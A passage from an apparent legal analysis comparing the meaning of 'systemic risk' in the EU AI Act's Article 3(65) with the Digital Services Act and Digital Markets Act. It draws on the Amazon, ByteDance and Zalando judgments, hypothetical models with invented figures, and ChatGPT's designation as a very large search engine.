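The Commission's 2023 study on Russian disinformation comes closest to explaining when a harmful effect becomes systemic. It applied the DSA's rules on risk to Kremlin-aligned social media accounts and, as Kutterer describes it, required a smaller audience for more dangerous content. To count as systemic, a misleading claim about energy prices might need millions of viewers, while a call to attack refugees in a particular town might need only a few thousand.

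The same reasoning can apply to AI models. The figures in this example are invented. Model A is a popular assistant that sometimes gives false advice about storing food. Model B is a specialised research assistant that could help a malicious user spread a dangerous pathogen.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the EU | 20,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance per user, per year, of causing harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
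| People harmed each time | 1 | 100,000 |
| Expected number of people harmed per year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Typical harm | A few days of stomach illness | Permanent lung damage |
| Do much weaker models cause the same harm as often? | Yes | No |

For Model A, 20 million users multiplied by a chance of 1 in 1,000 gives 20,000 cases a year. For Model B, 2,000 users multiplied by a chance of 1 in 10,000 gives 0.2 outbreaks a year, or one every five years on average. Each outbreak harms 100,000 people, so Model B also has 20,000 expected victims a year, with one ten-thousandth of the users. Under Recital 79 of the DSA, Model B's risk would be more serious, because lung damage is permanent and food poisoning usually passes.

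This fits the final wording of Article 3(65), in which foreseeable harm can take the place of reach, and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with both a model's capabilities and its reach. The last row of the table has no counterpart in the study. Weaker models give equally bad advice about food, so Model A's risk is probably not "specific to" high-impact capabilities and would fall outside the AI Act's definition despite the 20,000 cases. Model B's risk would pass that test, but its provider could still argue that a risk from a tool with 2,000 users cannot spread "at scale across the value chain". Whether that argument succeeds would depend on whether the harm itself has to spread that way.

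Another reason for caution about the study is that it concerned audiences, the people who see harmful content and may be influenced by it. Model B's users are mostly innocent researchers, and the victims of an outbreak might never have heard of the model. Counting its users can therefore help estimate how many people could misuse it, but not how many it could harm.

The DSA also applies the idea only to services that are already very large. A forum with 2,000 members has no duties under Article 34, however dangerous its posts are, because recital 76 ties the heaviest duties to "significant reach". The study can justify treating a post with a small audience as a systemic risk on a huge platform, but it does not show that the DSA would treat a small service that way. Under the AI Act, a little-used model can have systemic risk, which Palumbo considers a significant difference between the two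 laws.

### How different the two concepts are

Palumbo nonetheless concludes that the two notions of systemic risk may differ very little in practice. The two laws protect largely overlapping interests, and the resulting harm can be the same even though it spreads differently through a platform than through a model. Palumbo reads "systemic" in both laws as covering risks from a technological system as well as risks to a system in society, such as the public debate before an election.

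Hacker and colleagues find the AI Act's concept much narrower than the DSA's and prefer the DSA's, mainly because it is not limited to the most advanced platforms. A social network with 100 million users keeps its duties under the DSA even if its technology is ten years old. But an AI model can stop being one of the most advanced because a competitor releases a better one, even though the same people keep using it with the same results.

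They also call the market-based logic of the AI Act's definition "entirely foreign to the DSA". This slightly overstates the difference, because Recital 78 of the DSA mentions the "related impact on the internal market" of a platform that grows quickly. But they are right about the duty in Article 34, which does not make market impact a condition for treating a risk as systemic.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Palumbo mainly compares the harms that the laws are meant to prevent, while Hacker and colleagues also examine where those harms come from. If a very large job-search platform used a language model that systematically ranked women below equally qualified men, the harm under both laws would be discrimination against a large group. The platform would have to assess that harm under the DSA whether the model was new or old. Under the AI Act, the model's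 provider would have to assess it as a systemic risk only if the most advanced models made the discrimination significantly worse than weaker ones did.

Hacker and colleagues therefore have the better argument about what a provider must assess. Palumbo's comparison gives little weight to the words "specific to", which can exclude a risk from the AI Act even when the DSA covers that kind of harm. The comparison is more useful once a risk meets that requirement, since there is then little reason to think that harm to privacy or public health means something different for a model than for a platform.

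CMPF, a research centre on media freedom in Florence, points out that the DSA explicitly requires platforms to consider the freedom and pluralism of the media, while the AI Act's definition never mentions the media. It adds that the AI Act's duties fall on developers and are largely detached from what happens when content spreads. A provider that knew to look in the Charter could still find media freedom there, under "fundamental rights".

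### How much of the DSA's meaning transfers

The evidence that the AI Act borrowed its wording is stronger for the Digital Services Act than for financial law. The wording is close in English and French, though less so in German. The leaked text, Recital 110 and the three shared interests are good evidence that the borrowing was deliberate, and they make coincidence unlikely.

The two laws also have fairly similar purposes. Both are meant to protect people and society from the side effects of powerful technology, and both put the Commission in charge of the most powerful companies. But the DSA deals with a service and its users, while Article 3(65) starts from the capabilities of a model. That difference might not matter if the two laws were as closely linked as those in *Reha Training*, but their link is looser.

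The lack of a settled interpretation is a more serious weakness. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the DSA, against the social network X, on 18 December 2023, ten days after the political deal on the AI Act. The negotiators could have read the 2023 study, but they had no body of decisions to draw on. Later cases have not settled the meaning of "foreseeable", and the General Court's ruling in *Amazon v Commission* concerns why very large platforms have special duties.

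Some of the AI Act's wording is also evidence against reading its definition in line with the DSA. The word "reasonably" is minor evidence. The limit to high-impact capabilities and the requirement of a significant market impact are much clearer evidence, and they rule out importing the DSA's concept of systemic risk as a whole. But they concern other parts of the definition, so a court could still give the phrase about negative effects the meaning it has in the DSA.

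The DSA's meaning of the phrase should therefore carry over to the AI Act in part. In both laws, "actual or foreseeable" means that a company must consider harm before it happens, and a court could safely read the AI Act that way even without the DSA. The factors in the DSA's recital 79 can help assess how serious a negative effect is. For example, the Commission could use them to ask the provider of Model B how many people an outbreak might affect and whether they would recover. But it could not rely on the DSA's list to make the provider of Model A assess every risk to minors or every piece of illegal content. For each of those, it would first have to identify an interest protected by Article 3(65) and then show that the risk met the rest of the definition.

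## "Significant impact on the Union market due to their reach": the Digital Markets Act

Article 34 of the DSA does not require a systemic risk to have a significant impact on any market. The closest earlier wording is in Article 3(1)(a) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to have "a significant impact on the internal market". The AI Act's negotiators moved those same words from a test for classifying models into the definition of systemic risk, where they remained until early 2024. But the AI Act applies the requirement to a risk rather than to a company, as the DMA does.

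### What each DMA threshold measures

To be a gatekeeper under Article 3(1) of the Digital Markets Act, a company must meet three requirements, none of which contains a number. Article 3(2) therefore sets thresholds for each requirement, and a company that reaches the thresholds for a requirement is presumed to meet it.

| Requirement | Thresholds for the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
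| A core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

A "core platform service" is one of ten kinds of service, including search engines, social networks and operating systems.

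The DMA presumes that a company has a significant impact on the internal market based only on its turnover or market value and the number of member states it serves. It uses the number of users to presume that businesses rely on the service to reach customers and, if the thresholds are met year after year, that the service's position is durable. (The DSA also uses the figure of 45 million users, as its threshold for very large services.) So if a messaging app had 60 million users in the EU but its owner was worth €20 billion and earned €1 billion a year there, the DMA would not presume that the owner had a significant impact on the internal market.

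### The same number in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission uses to decide which models have systemic risk. Point (f), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is whether a model "has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". A model is presumed to have such an impact when its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

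The negotiators seem to have combined the wording of one DMA requirement with a number from another. In the DMA, having 10,000 business users helps to show that a service is a gateway, but in Annex XIII it is enough for a presumption of market impact. No public document explains the change, but it is sensible, because a model has no turnover or market value of its own and affects the market largely through what other businesses do with it. The number of those businesses is therefore a reasonable measure of its reach.

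The DMA counts business users who are active during the year, while Annex XIII counts registered business users, even if they never use the model again. The DMA also requires 45 million end users, whereas Annex XIII lists the number of registered end users as a separate criterion with no threshold. The annex has no counterpart to the DMA's requirement of three member states, so all 10,000 businesses could be in Germany.

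The two acts may also mean different things by "business user". Under the DMA, a business user is someone who uses the platform in a commercial or professional capacity to provide goods or services to end users, such as a shop that sells through an online marketplace. The AI Act does not define the term. A factory that uses a model only to summarise its own maintenance records does not reach customers through the model, but it could still count towards the AI Act's 10,000.

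### How the General Court read "significant impact"

The leading decision on market impact under the DMA is the *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had challenged the Commission's September 2023 decision to designate it as a gatekeeper. The company accepted that it met the thresholds. It was worth more than €75 billion, and TikTok was available in every member state and had 125 million EU end users in 2022. But ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, and it argued that its real impact on the internal market was small.

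The Commission had dismissed the turnover figures as irrelevant because ByteDance had met the alternative threshold for market value. The General Court held that this was an error of law. Low turnover cannot rebut the presumption by itself, because the presumption would then apply only to companies that met both thresholds rather than either one. But a company may use low turnover together with other evidence to show that its presence in the EU is limited and that its market value does not reflect a potential to earn money from users there.

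ByteDance still lost despite the error, because its other arguments failed. It had pointed out that its value came mainly from its business in China. The Court replied that the threshold concerns a company's worldwide value, and that ByteDance could use wealth from China to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance also mentioned cultural and regulatory barriers facing its Asian businesses in the EU, but it produced no evidence that these prevented it from using its wealth there, and TikTok's rapid growth in Europe suggested that they did not.

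The Court treated "significant impact" as a matter of present or potential economic strength. It explained, drawing on recital 17 of the DMA, that high EU turnover and a large number of users show that a company can already earn money from those users, while a high market value with the same number of users shows that it may be able to do so soon. TikTok was still at an early stage of earning money in the EU, but that did not prevent ByteDance from having a significant impact.

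User numbers therefore matter to market impact under the DMA, even though no user threshold creates a presumption of it. The Court relied on how far TikTok exceeded the thresholds for both end users and business users, so Annex XIII departs less from the DMA than the thresholds alone suggest. But the Court used the numbers as evidence of future income, and in this part of the judgment it did not need to consider whether TikTok harmed anyone.

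### Rebutting the presumption

A company that contests its gatekeeper status under Article 3(5) of the DMA must do so when it notifies the Commission, and it has the burden of proof. Its evidence must relate directly to the thresholds but need not consist of figures. Recital 23 excludes economic arguments about market definition or about efficiencies from the company's conduct.

ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to make the Commission open a market investigation, a fuller inquiry into whether the company is a gatekeeper. The General Court disagreed. It inferred from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5) that a company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. If they do not, the Commission may reject them without an investigation.

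ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, and its Grand Chamber heard the case on 12 May 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi proposed that the Court dismiss the appeal. The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled by early December 2026.

Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the standard of a high degree of plausibility and added that the Commission must open a market investigation if a company meets that standard. The opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments. Those Schrepel describes concern the standard of proof and whether TikTok is a gateway, not the meaning of market impact.

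More recent cases do little to clarify that meaning. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court upheld Apple's designation in July 2026 after considering whether the different versions of the App Store are a single service. A September judgment on web browsers concerned the presumption about gateways, according to the case summary in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026).

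The standard of proof may matter to AI providers, because Article 52(2) of the AI Act also uses the DMA's phrase "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The Commission could ask a provider that contests its model's classification for the same high degree of plausibility. But the General Court inferred that standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Article 52 contains only the first, so a provider could reasonably argue for a lower standard. Annex XIII has no rules on how to rebut its presumption about business users.

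### A model with 12,000 business customers

Suppose a software company sells access to its own language model. It has 12,000 registered business users in the EU, and 7,000 of them used the model in the past year. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| The company's figures | Under the DMA | Under Annex XIII of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| EU turnover of €400 million | Far below €7.5 billion | Not a criterion |
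| Market value of €6 billion | Far below €75 billion | Not a criterion |
| 12,000 registered business users | Not the relevant number | Above 10,000: high market impact presumed |
| 7,000 active business users | Below 10,000 | Not the relevant number |
| 3 million end users, all registered and active each month | Below 45 million | A criterion, but with no threshold |

The company isn't close to being a gatekeeper. Its turnover is about 5% of the DMA's turnover threshold and its market value is 8% of the market value threshold, so there is no presumption of market impact. The Commission can designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation, but it would still have to show that the company met all three requirements and place the model in one of the listed categories of core platform service. Those include cloud computing and virtual assistants but not AI models as such.

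Under the AI Act, the same company's model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market. To find that the model has systemic risk, the Commission would also have to weigh the other criteria in Annex XIII and decide that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

The presumption would also leave part of Article 3(65) unproved. If a model has a "high" impact because of its reach, the Commission can reasonably argue that the impact is "significant" too. But the presumption is about the model, while the definition is about a particular risk. Suppose the model sometimes leaves a step out of the safety instructions it writes for factory machines, and much older models do so just as often. The 12,000 customers show how widely the faulty instructions could spread, but the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

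The opposite can also happen. If a company worth €200 billion runs a search engine in every member state and supplies a very advanced model to 300 laboratories, the DMA presumes that the company has a significant impact on the internal market, but Annex XIII creates no presumption about its model. A provider's economic strength is therefore a poor guide to the reach of its model.

### Two readings of "Union market"

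Hacker and colleagues distinguish two readings of "Union market" in Article 3(65). On the economic reading, it means commercial interests such as trade, prices and competition. This reading would fit the AI Act's roots in product-safety law and its legal basis in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market.

They prefer the wider reading, on which the market includes the rights and rules that constitute it. They argue that the Union market is a legal creation rather than a space of free exchange that existed before regulation, an idea they trace to the economic historian Karl Polanyi. On this view, fundamental rights are among the market's rules, so serious damage to those rights is an impact on the market. They also point out that the AI Act covers uses of AI far outside ordinary commerce and that, under Article 1(1), it is meant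 to protect fundamental rights as well as improve the internal market.

The difference would matter if an advanced model could work out people's religion from their anonymous posts. On the economic reading, the Commission would have to show a significant commercial effect, such as customers abandoning online services for fear of exposure. On the wider reading, a serious loss of privacy across the EU could be enough.

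The wider reading has a problem, which Hacker and colleagues partly acknowledge. Under Article 3(65), harm to fundamental rights is a possible cause of an impact on the market, so the impact ought to be something more than the harm. If every violation of rights were also a market impact, the words "on the Union market" would add nothing. Defenders could answer that the phrase still sets a minimum size, because the impact must be significant, and excludes harm with no effect in the EU. That is reasonable, but the drafters could have achieved the same result by writing "in the Union", as in the DSA.

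Palumbo reaches a similar result without redefining the market, by pointing out that large harms to society affect the market indirectly. Palumbo bases this point on Article 114, arguing that courts should interpret both the AI Act and the DSA with the internal market in mind. In the example, the Commission could rely on the indirect commercial effects of people losing trust in online services.

The shared legal basis is weaker evidence than Palumbo suggests. Article 114 is also the basis of the DMA, where market impact means economic strength, and of the DSA, where systemic risk does not depend on market impact. It explains why the EU could adopt all three laws, but not what a phrase in one of them means. The AI Act presumably includes the market-impact condition for a reason, since the DSA does without it.

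Palumbo notes that the AI Act has a second legal basis, Article 16 of the same treaty, on the protection of personal data. Recital 3 of the AI Act limits this basis to specific rules, such as those on biometric identification by the police. It therefore has little to do with general-purpose models and gives little support to the wider reading.

The wording's origin in the DMA modestly supports the economic reading. Turnover, market value and the ability to earn money from users are all commercial measures, and nothing in the ByteDance judgment's account of market impact concerns rights outside commerce. The DMA gives some support to the idea that law shapes the market, because its purpose is to make digital markets "contestable and fair", but that fairness is mainly between a gatekeeper and the businesses that depend on it. Treating religious privacy as part of the market would go well beyond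 that.

An economic reading that includes indirect effects fits the text of Article 3(65) best. It gives the words "Union market" a purpose and still covers most large harms, though it may exclude some serious rights violations that have little commercial effect.

### Whether the DMA's meaning transfers

The five conditions for carrying a meaning over from an older law give a mixed result. The wording is close to the DMA's. The change from "internal market" to "Union market" was probably editorial, but the DMA's market-impact requirement contains nothing equivalent to "due to their reach". The November 2023 draft is good evidence that the phrase was borrowed deliberately, although no recital names the DMA as the source.

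The two laws' purposes are much further apart. The DMA limits what powerful companies can do to their competitors and business customers, and a company can have a significant impact simply by being large. Article 3(65) of the AI Act is part of a system for finding and reducing dangers. The market value of a model's owner can help show that the owner has economic power, but not that the model could help someone attack a power station.

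The phrase also had no settled interpretation when the negotiators borrowed it. They could have read the DMA's thresholds and the Commission's decision on ByteDance, but the General Court did not give its judgment until 17 July 2024, five days after the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. That judgment deals mainly with how to rebut a presumption, and the appeal is still pending.

Annex XIII is the clearest sign against reading the DMA's financial thresholds into the AI Act. It presumes market impact from the number of business users a model has, and includes neither turnover nor market value. Since the AI Act already has a measure designed for models, a court would have little reason to bring in the DMA's thresholds.

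There is a parallel in the ByteDance appeal. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the judgment under appeal. He also observes that, on Biondi's reading, the DMA's rules of proof are the reverse of those in EU competition law, which he attributes to the DMA's design, not to an error in the opinion. If the Court follows the opinion, it will have interpreted the DMA's presumption mainly through the DMA's own text, even though the DMA resembles competition law in other ways. The AI Act is less closely related to the DMA than the DMA is to competition law, so it is harder to argue that the Court should interpret the AI Act through the DMA.

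The DMA's meaning of "significant impact" should therefore not carry over to Article 3(65). A small provider could not escape its duties by showing that its turnover was below €7.5 billion. The Commission also could not use a large provider's market value to prove that a risk from its model had a significant impact. Using market value this way would also be a problem for legal certainty, because providers could not tell from the AI Act that it would count.

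The ByteDance judgment can still help with evidence, because it shows that a product can matter to the market before it earns much and that fast user growth is a good reason to expect a larger impact soon. The Commission could reason similarly about a model that a provider gives away to thousands of businesses. But it would have to adapt the reasoning, because a free model's impact may come from what those businesses build with it, even if the provider never earns anything.

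## What the General Court said about systemic risk in Amazon v Commission

Amazon argued before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, that "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act (DSA) should mean roughly what it means in finance. The court rejected the argument on 19 November 2025 in one short paragraph of a long judgment. No EU court had explained the DSA's term in any detail before. Amazon and the Commission have both appealed, so the explanation may not stand.

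### How the question arose

Amazon Store is the shopping site where Amazon and several million other sellers offer goods. In February 2023 Amazon announced that the site had more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and in April the Commission designated it as a very large platform. Amazon challenged the provision that sets the threshold, Article 33(1) of the DSA, but did not dispute that the store met the threshold, according to the General Court's judgment in Case T-367/23 (2025).

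A company that challenges a decision before the EU courts may also argue that the law behind the decision is invalid, which is called a plea of illegality. Amazon claimed that Article 33(1) breached five of its rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. It argued that the duties of very large platforms are expensive and are meant to reduce systemic risks that marketplaces do not cause.

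The General Court agreed that the duties restrict the freedom to conduct a business (paragraph 54). But lawmakers have broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, so the Court would intervene only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" (paragraphs 57 and 58). Amazon therefore had to show that the lawmakers were obviously wrong about marketplaces, not just that they might have been.

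### The financial argument and the Court's answer

Paragraph 69 contains Amazon's argument, based on the word "systemic", that marketplaces cannot cause systemic risks. Amazon argued that financial institutions have interconnected businesses and form a "global financial system", whereas marketplaces do not depend on one another. It added that marketplaces, social networks and search services do not form a system together either, and that there is no "risk of contagion between them".

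In paragraph 70, the General Court replied that the DSA aims to reduce risks "to society as a whole" that might reach a "significant part" of the EU's population, rather than risks that marketplaces pose as parts of a system. A marketplace can cause risks to society even if it is independent of every other platform.

Amazon argued for the financial meaning of systemic risk, and the Court rejected it. The Court relied on recital 76 of the DSA, under which very large platforms may cause "societal risks, different in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones (paragraph 64). It did not examine financial law, cite the ESRB regulation or ask whether Amazon had described the financial concept correctly.

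Amazon's version of the financial concept was narrow. Contagion is only part of what worries financial experts, who also look for common exposures, such as many institutions relying on one supplier. Millions of sellers rely on Amazon Store in much the same way, so a fuller account of the concept might have hurt Amazon's case.

Amazon also argued, on the facts, that advertisements and reviews on a marketplace are mostly about products and so pose no risk to elections, public health or children (paragraph 71). The Court pointed to Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigning, discriminatory content and pictures of children cycling without helmets (paragraph 72). Those rules suggest that advertisers were likely to submit such material. Amazon also did not deny that its store contained illegal content despite its efforts to remove it (paragraph 73). The Court concluded that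 the lawmakers had made no manifest error in considering that marketplaces with 45 million users "may give rise to various systemic risks" listed in Article 34(1) (paragraph 77).

### What the number of users shows

Under the DSA, the number of users determines which services have to look for systemic risks. A case analysis by Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a project at Columbia University, states that services above the threshold "are considered to pose 'systemic risks'". This is slightly stronger than the Court's wording, which was that they "may" pose such risks. Each service still has to find out which risks it poses.

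User numbers matter because they show how many people a danger could reach. Amazon claimed that dangerous products do not spread faster on larger platforms. The Court found no evidence for this and added that, in any case, more people can obtain such products on a bigger platform (paragraph 74).

Amazon also argued that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces (paragraph 143). Even if that is true, a large marketplace may do more harm in total. Suppose one in 10,000 users buys a dangerous phone charger on a marketplace with 45 million users, and one in 2,000 does so on a marketplace with 2 million. The small marketplace is five times as dangerous for each user, but 4,500 people buy a dangerous charger on the large one and 1,000 on the small one. The Court reasoned similarly that a marketplace with 45 million users may expose a significant part of the EU to illegal content in future,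 even if its checks have worked well so far (paragraph 145).

Counting users across the whole EU works less well for a danger concentrated in one country. A platform used by most people in a small member state could disturb a national election with far fewer than 45 million users. When Amazon raised this problem (paragraph 148), the Court replied that the EU has its own democratic process and that such a platform is "less likely" to cause systemic risks at EU level (paragraphs 149 and 150). That explains why the threshold is lawful, but it doesn't remove the danger to the national election.

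Amazon would have preferred a test of each service's actual effects, or a presumption that companies could rebut, as in the DMA (paragraph 83). The Commission had considered such "qualitative" criteria when it proposed the DSA but rejected them because deciding case by case would take longer and cost more, and could create legal uncertainty. The Court accepted those reasons (paragraphs 84 and 85). A platform above the threshold therefore cannot avoid designation by proving that it is harmless.

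Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had lost a similar case in September 2025. It sells its own goods and also lets other sellers use its site through a "Partner Programme". Only the programme counts as an online platform, and Zalando estimated from the value of sales that the programme had about 30 million users. According to the General Court's press release on *Zalando v Commission* (2025), Case T-348/23, Zalando could not tell which of its more than 83 million users had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission could count them all.

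The Court also rejected Zalando's argument that the threshold was disproportionate. As in Amazon's case, it reasoned that a marketplace of that size could bring dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the EU's population. Courthouse News reported that Zalando said afterwards that its "highly curated business model" posed no systemic risk, but that argument does not prevent designation if the service has enough users.

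Zalando had also complained that the DSA's rules for counting users were unclear. The DMA's rules are more detailed, but the General Court did not consider them relevant to whether the DSA was clear enough, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). This is a small sign that the Court is willing to judge each law separately, even when both date from the same year and require counting much the same thing.

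### Holdings and remarks

Unlike courts in England and the United States, EU courts do not formally separate binding holdings from passing remarks, but some statements in the Amazon judgment mattered more to the result than others.

| Statement in the Amazon judgment | Paragraphs | Importance to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure is unlawful | 57–58, 79 | Essential: it set the standard for the whole argument on business freedom |
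| A service need not belong to an interconnected system to cause systemic risks | 69–70 | Essential: it answered Amazon's argument about the meaning of the term |
| Marketplaces with 45 million users may cause risks listed in Article 34(1) | 77 | Essential |
| The 45 million threshold is not arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate | 135, 145–151 | Essential to the argument on equal treatment |
| Qualitative criteria would be slower and costlier to apply | 84–85 | Supporting: a milder alternative would not have been enough to make the law invalid |
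| Consumer protection can justify significant costs | 59, 120 | Supporting: Amazon had not estimated the cost of changing its systems |
| The EU has its own democratic process | 149 | A remark in answer to an example |
| The largest platforms are "de facto public spaces" | 156 | Background, quoted from the Commission's impact assessment |

In paragraph 70, the Court held that a risk can be systemic without interconnection, but it did not give a complete test for when a risk is systemic. It did not say how severe a harm must be, or whether a "significant part" of the population must always be close to the 10% that the user threshold represents. It also did not need to decide how large any particular risk on Amazon Store was.

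### The appeals

Amazon had appealed by 2 February 2026, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission has also appealed, even though it won. It argues that the judges should not have allowed Amazon's plea of illegality, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission had told the General Court that Amazon was really attacking the duties in Articles 34 to 43, which were not the legal basis of the designation (paragraph 23).

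If the Court of Justice agrees, the General Court should not have considered what "systemic" means. Paragraph 70 would then have little authority, even if nobody showed it was wrong.

According to the law professor Steve Peers's guide *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (2026), both appeals (C-40/26 P and C-47/26 P) and Zalando's (C-724/25 P) were still pending on 18 October 2026. The adult sites Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos also had challenges pending before the General Court. A fourth, Stripchat, lost its case on 14 October, although the Commission had already withdrawn its designation. The subject headings in InfoEUROPA's notice of that judgment, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), include legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard, but not the meaning of systemic risk.

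### What remains of the comparison with finance

The judgment led to a disagreement between two legal scholars. In *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, a post for the DSA Observatory research project, Palumbo welcomed the ruling as a break with financial law. The post criticised a working paper in which Catalin Gabriel Stanescu of the University of Southern Denmark had compared the DSA with financial supervision. Stanescu (2026) replied in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*.

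Neither scholar now argues that systemic risk under the DSA requires interconnection or a chain of failures. Stanescu accepts that paragraph 70 rules this out and denies that the working paper ever claimed it. They disagree about whether financial law is still a useful guide to the DSA.

Palumbo's best argument is that the General Court had to decide in Amazon v Commission whether "systemic" describes a risk that comes from a system or how far a risk's effects reach. The Court chose the second. An assessor should therefore look at the scale of a risk and its impact on the population, and connections between companies matter only if they increase either of these. This approach is practical because it gives platforms something they can try to measure.

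Stanescu's best argument is that the Court rejected only one use of the financial comparison. Financial law and the DSA both place heavier duties on actors whose size makes them dangerous. Both require precautions before any harm occurs, and in both fields the courts allow lawmakers wide discretion because the risks are complex and uncertain. The Amazon judgment upheld all of these features in the DSA.

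Stanescu is right that the Court decided little in paragraph 70, but the features that remain are not specific to finance. The cases the Court cited to support lawmakers' discretion concerned products such as tobacco, mineral water and glucose, not banks. Product-safety law also requires precautions before anyone is hurt. Even if lawmakers did model the DSA's supervision on financial law, that would not help anyone decide whether a particular risk is systemic. Palumbo's reading is more useful for that.

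They also disagree about whether the list of systemic risks in Article 34(1) is complete. Palumbo treats the list as open-ended when comparing the DSA with the AI Act, but in the post finds signs in the judgment that it is closed. The Court kept referring to the risks "referred to in Article 34(1)(a) to (d)" and, according to Palumbo, did not use the word "include". Stanescu replies that those were simply the risks relevant to the case. The judgment supports Stanescu's reading, because the Court states in each of paragraphs 66, 67 and 68 that systemic risks "include" the items on the list.

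### What carries over to the AI Act

The Amazon judgment does not mention the AI Act, and paragraph 70 explains only the DSA's objective. A court interpreting Article 3(65) of the AI Act could find the reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it. While the appeals are pending, "systemic risk" in the DSA also does not meet the condition that a phrase should have a settled interpretation before another law adopts it.

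The ruling supports the conclusion that "systemic risk" does not always refer to interconnected institutions in EU law, so the AI Act's use of the term does not by itself require interconnection. A provider that claimed its model was not part of any system would be repeating Amazon's argument.

The Court's reasoning about Amazon's advertising rules applies well to the AI Act because it concerns evidence rather than the meaning of a term. If an AI provider's terms of use forbid customers to plan cyberattacks with its model, the provider would find it hard to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. A lack of past incidents would not prove that there was no risk, either. But the Commission would still have to show that the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, since providers of much weaker models may forbid the same use.

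Article 3(65) of the AI Act also shares a phrase with the DSA that a comparison with Article 34(1) misses. Recital 75 of the DSA, which the Court quotes in paragraph 63, describes very large platforms as important "due to their reach", expressed in particular in the number of users. The exact match is partly an accident, because the drafts of the AI Act had "due to its reach" until early 2024. Still, the drafters may have combined the DMA's phrase about market impact with the DSA's phrase about reach. Recital 75 supports reading "reach" in the AI Act as the number of people who use a model, which is also the word's most natural meaning.

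The Court's reasoning does not imply that a large number of users is enough to make an AI risk systemic, because the AI Act also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, and the DSA has no equivalent requirement. The Court thought small platforms less likely to cause systemic risks at EU level, but an AI model with few users can still pose a systemic risk under Article 3(65), where foreseeable harm can take the place of reach.

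The phrase "society as a whole" is a more plausible link, because it appears in both paragraph 70 and the AI Act's list of protected interests, but it is still a weak one. The Commission could argue that any harm to a significant part of the population is harm to society as a whole. However, the Court was describing the DSA's general aim, under which thousands of separate injuries from unsafe chargers can count. In the AI Act, such a broad meaning would leave the other four protected interests with little purpose. The judgment also came after the AI Act, so it cannot show what the drafters meant.

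Amazon's defeat is a poor guide to how a provider would fare in a dispute over the classification of its model. Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, which is the kind of argument the DSA excludes. The judges in Amazon's case also asked whether lawmakers had made an obvious mistake, whereas in a classification dispute they would ask whether the Commission had applied the lawmakers' definition correctly. EU judges often give the Commission some discretion in technical assessments, such as how capable a model is, but they decide for themselves what the words of a law mean.

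The judgment would be a better guide if a provider challenged the AI Act itself, for example by arguing that the threshold of 10^25 training operations was an arbitrary way to identify dangerous models. The judges would probably again ask only whether the lawmakers' choice was manifestly inappropriate. The provider's case might be even harder to win than Amazon's, because the AI Act's threshold, unlike the DSA's, creates a presumption that a provider can rebut.

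## ChatGPT: one service and two systemic-risk laws

Amazon's case involved only the DSA's concept of systemic risk, but OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT also involves the AI Act's. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and general-purpose AI models generate its answers. OpenAI's most advanced models almost certainly exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. OpenAI therefore has to look for systemic risks in the service under the DSA and in those models under the AI Act.

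### What the Commission designated

The Commission announced the decision in press release IP/26/1772. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's short version of the release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the full release describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, including by searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Only Google Search and Bing were in that category before.

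Recital 119 of the AI Act had already suggested that a chatbot can be a search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into one answer. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) relies on this recital but also argues that ChatGPT is partly an online platform, because paying users can publish their own customised versions of it for others. The Commission designated it only as a search engine. Before the decision, a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* explained that ChatGPT can direct people to websites, and added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot like Grok, which is built into a social network.

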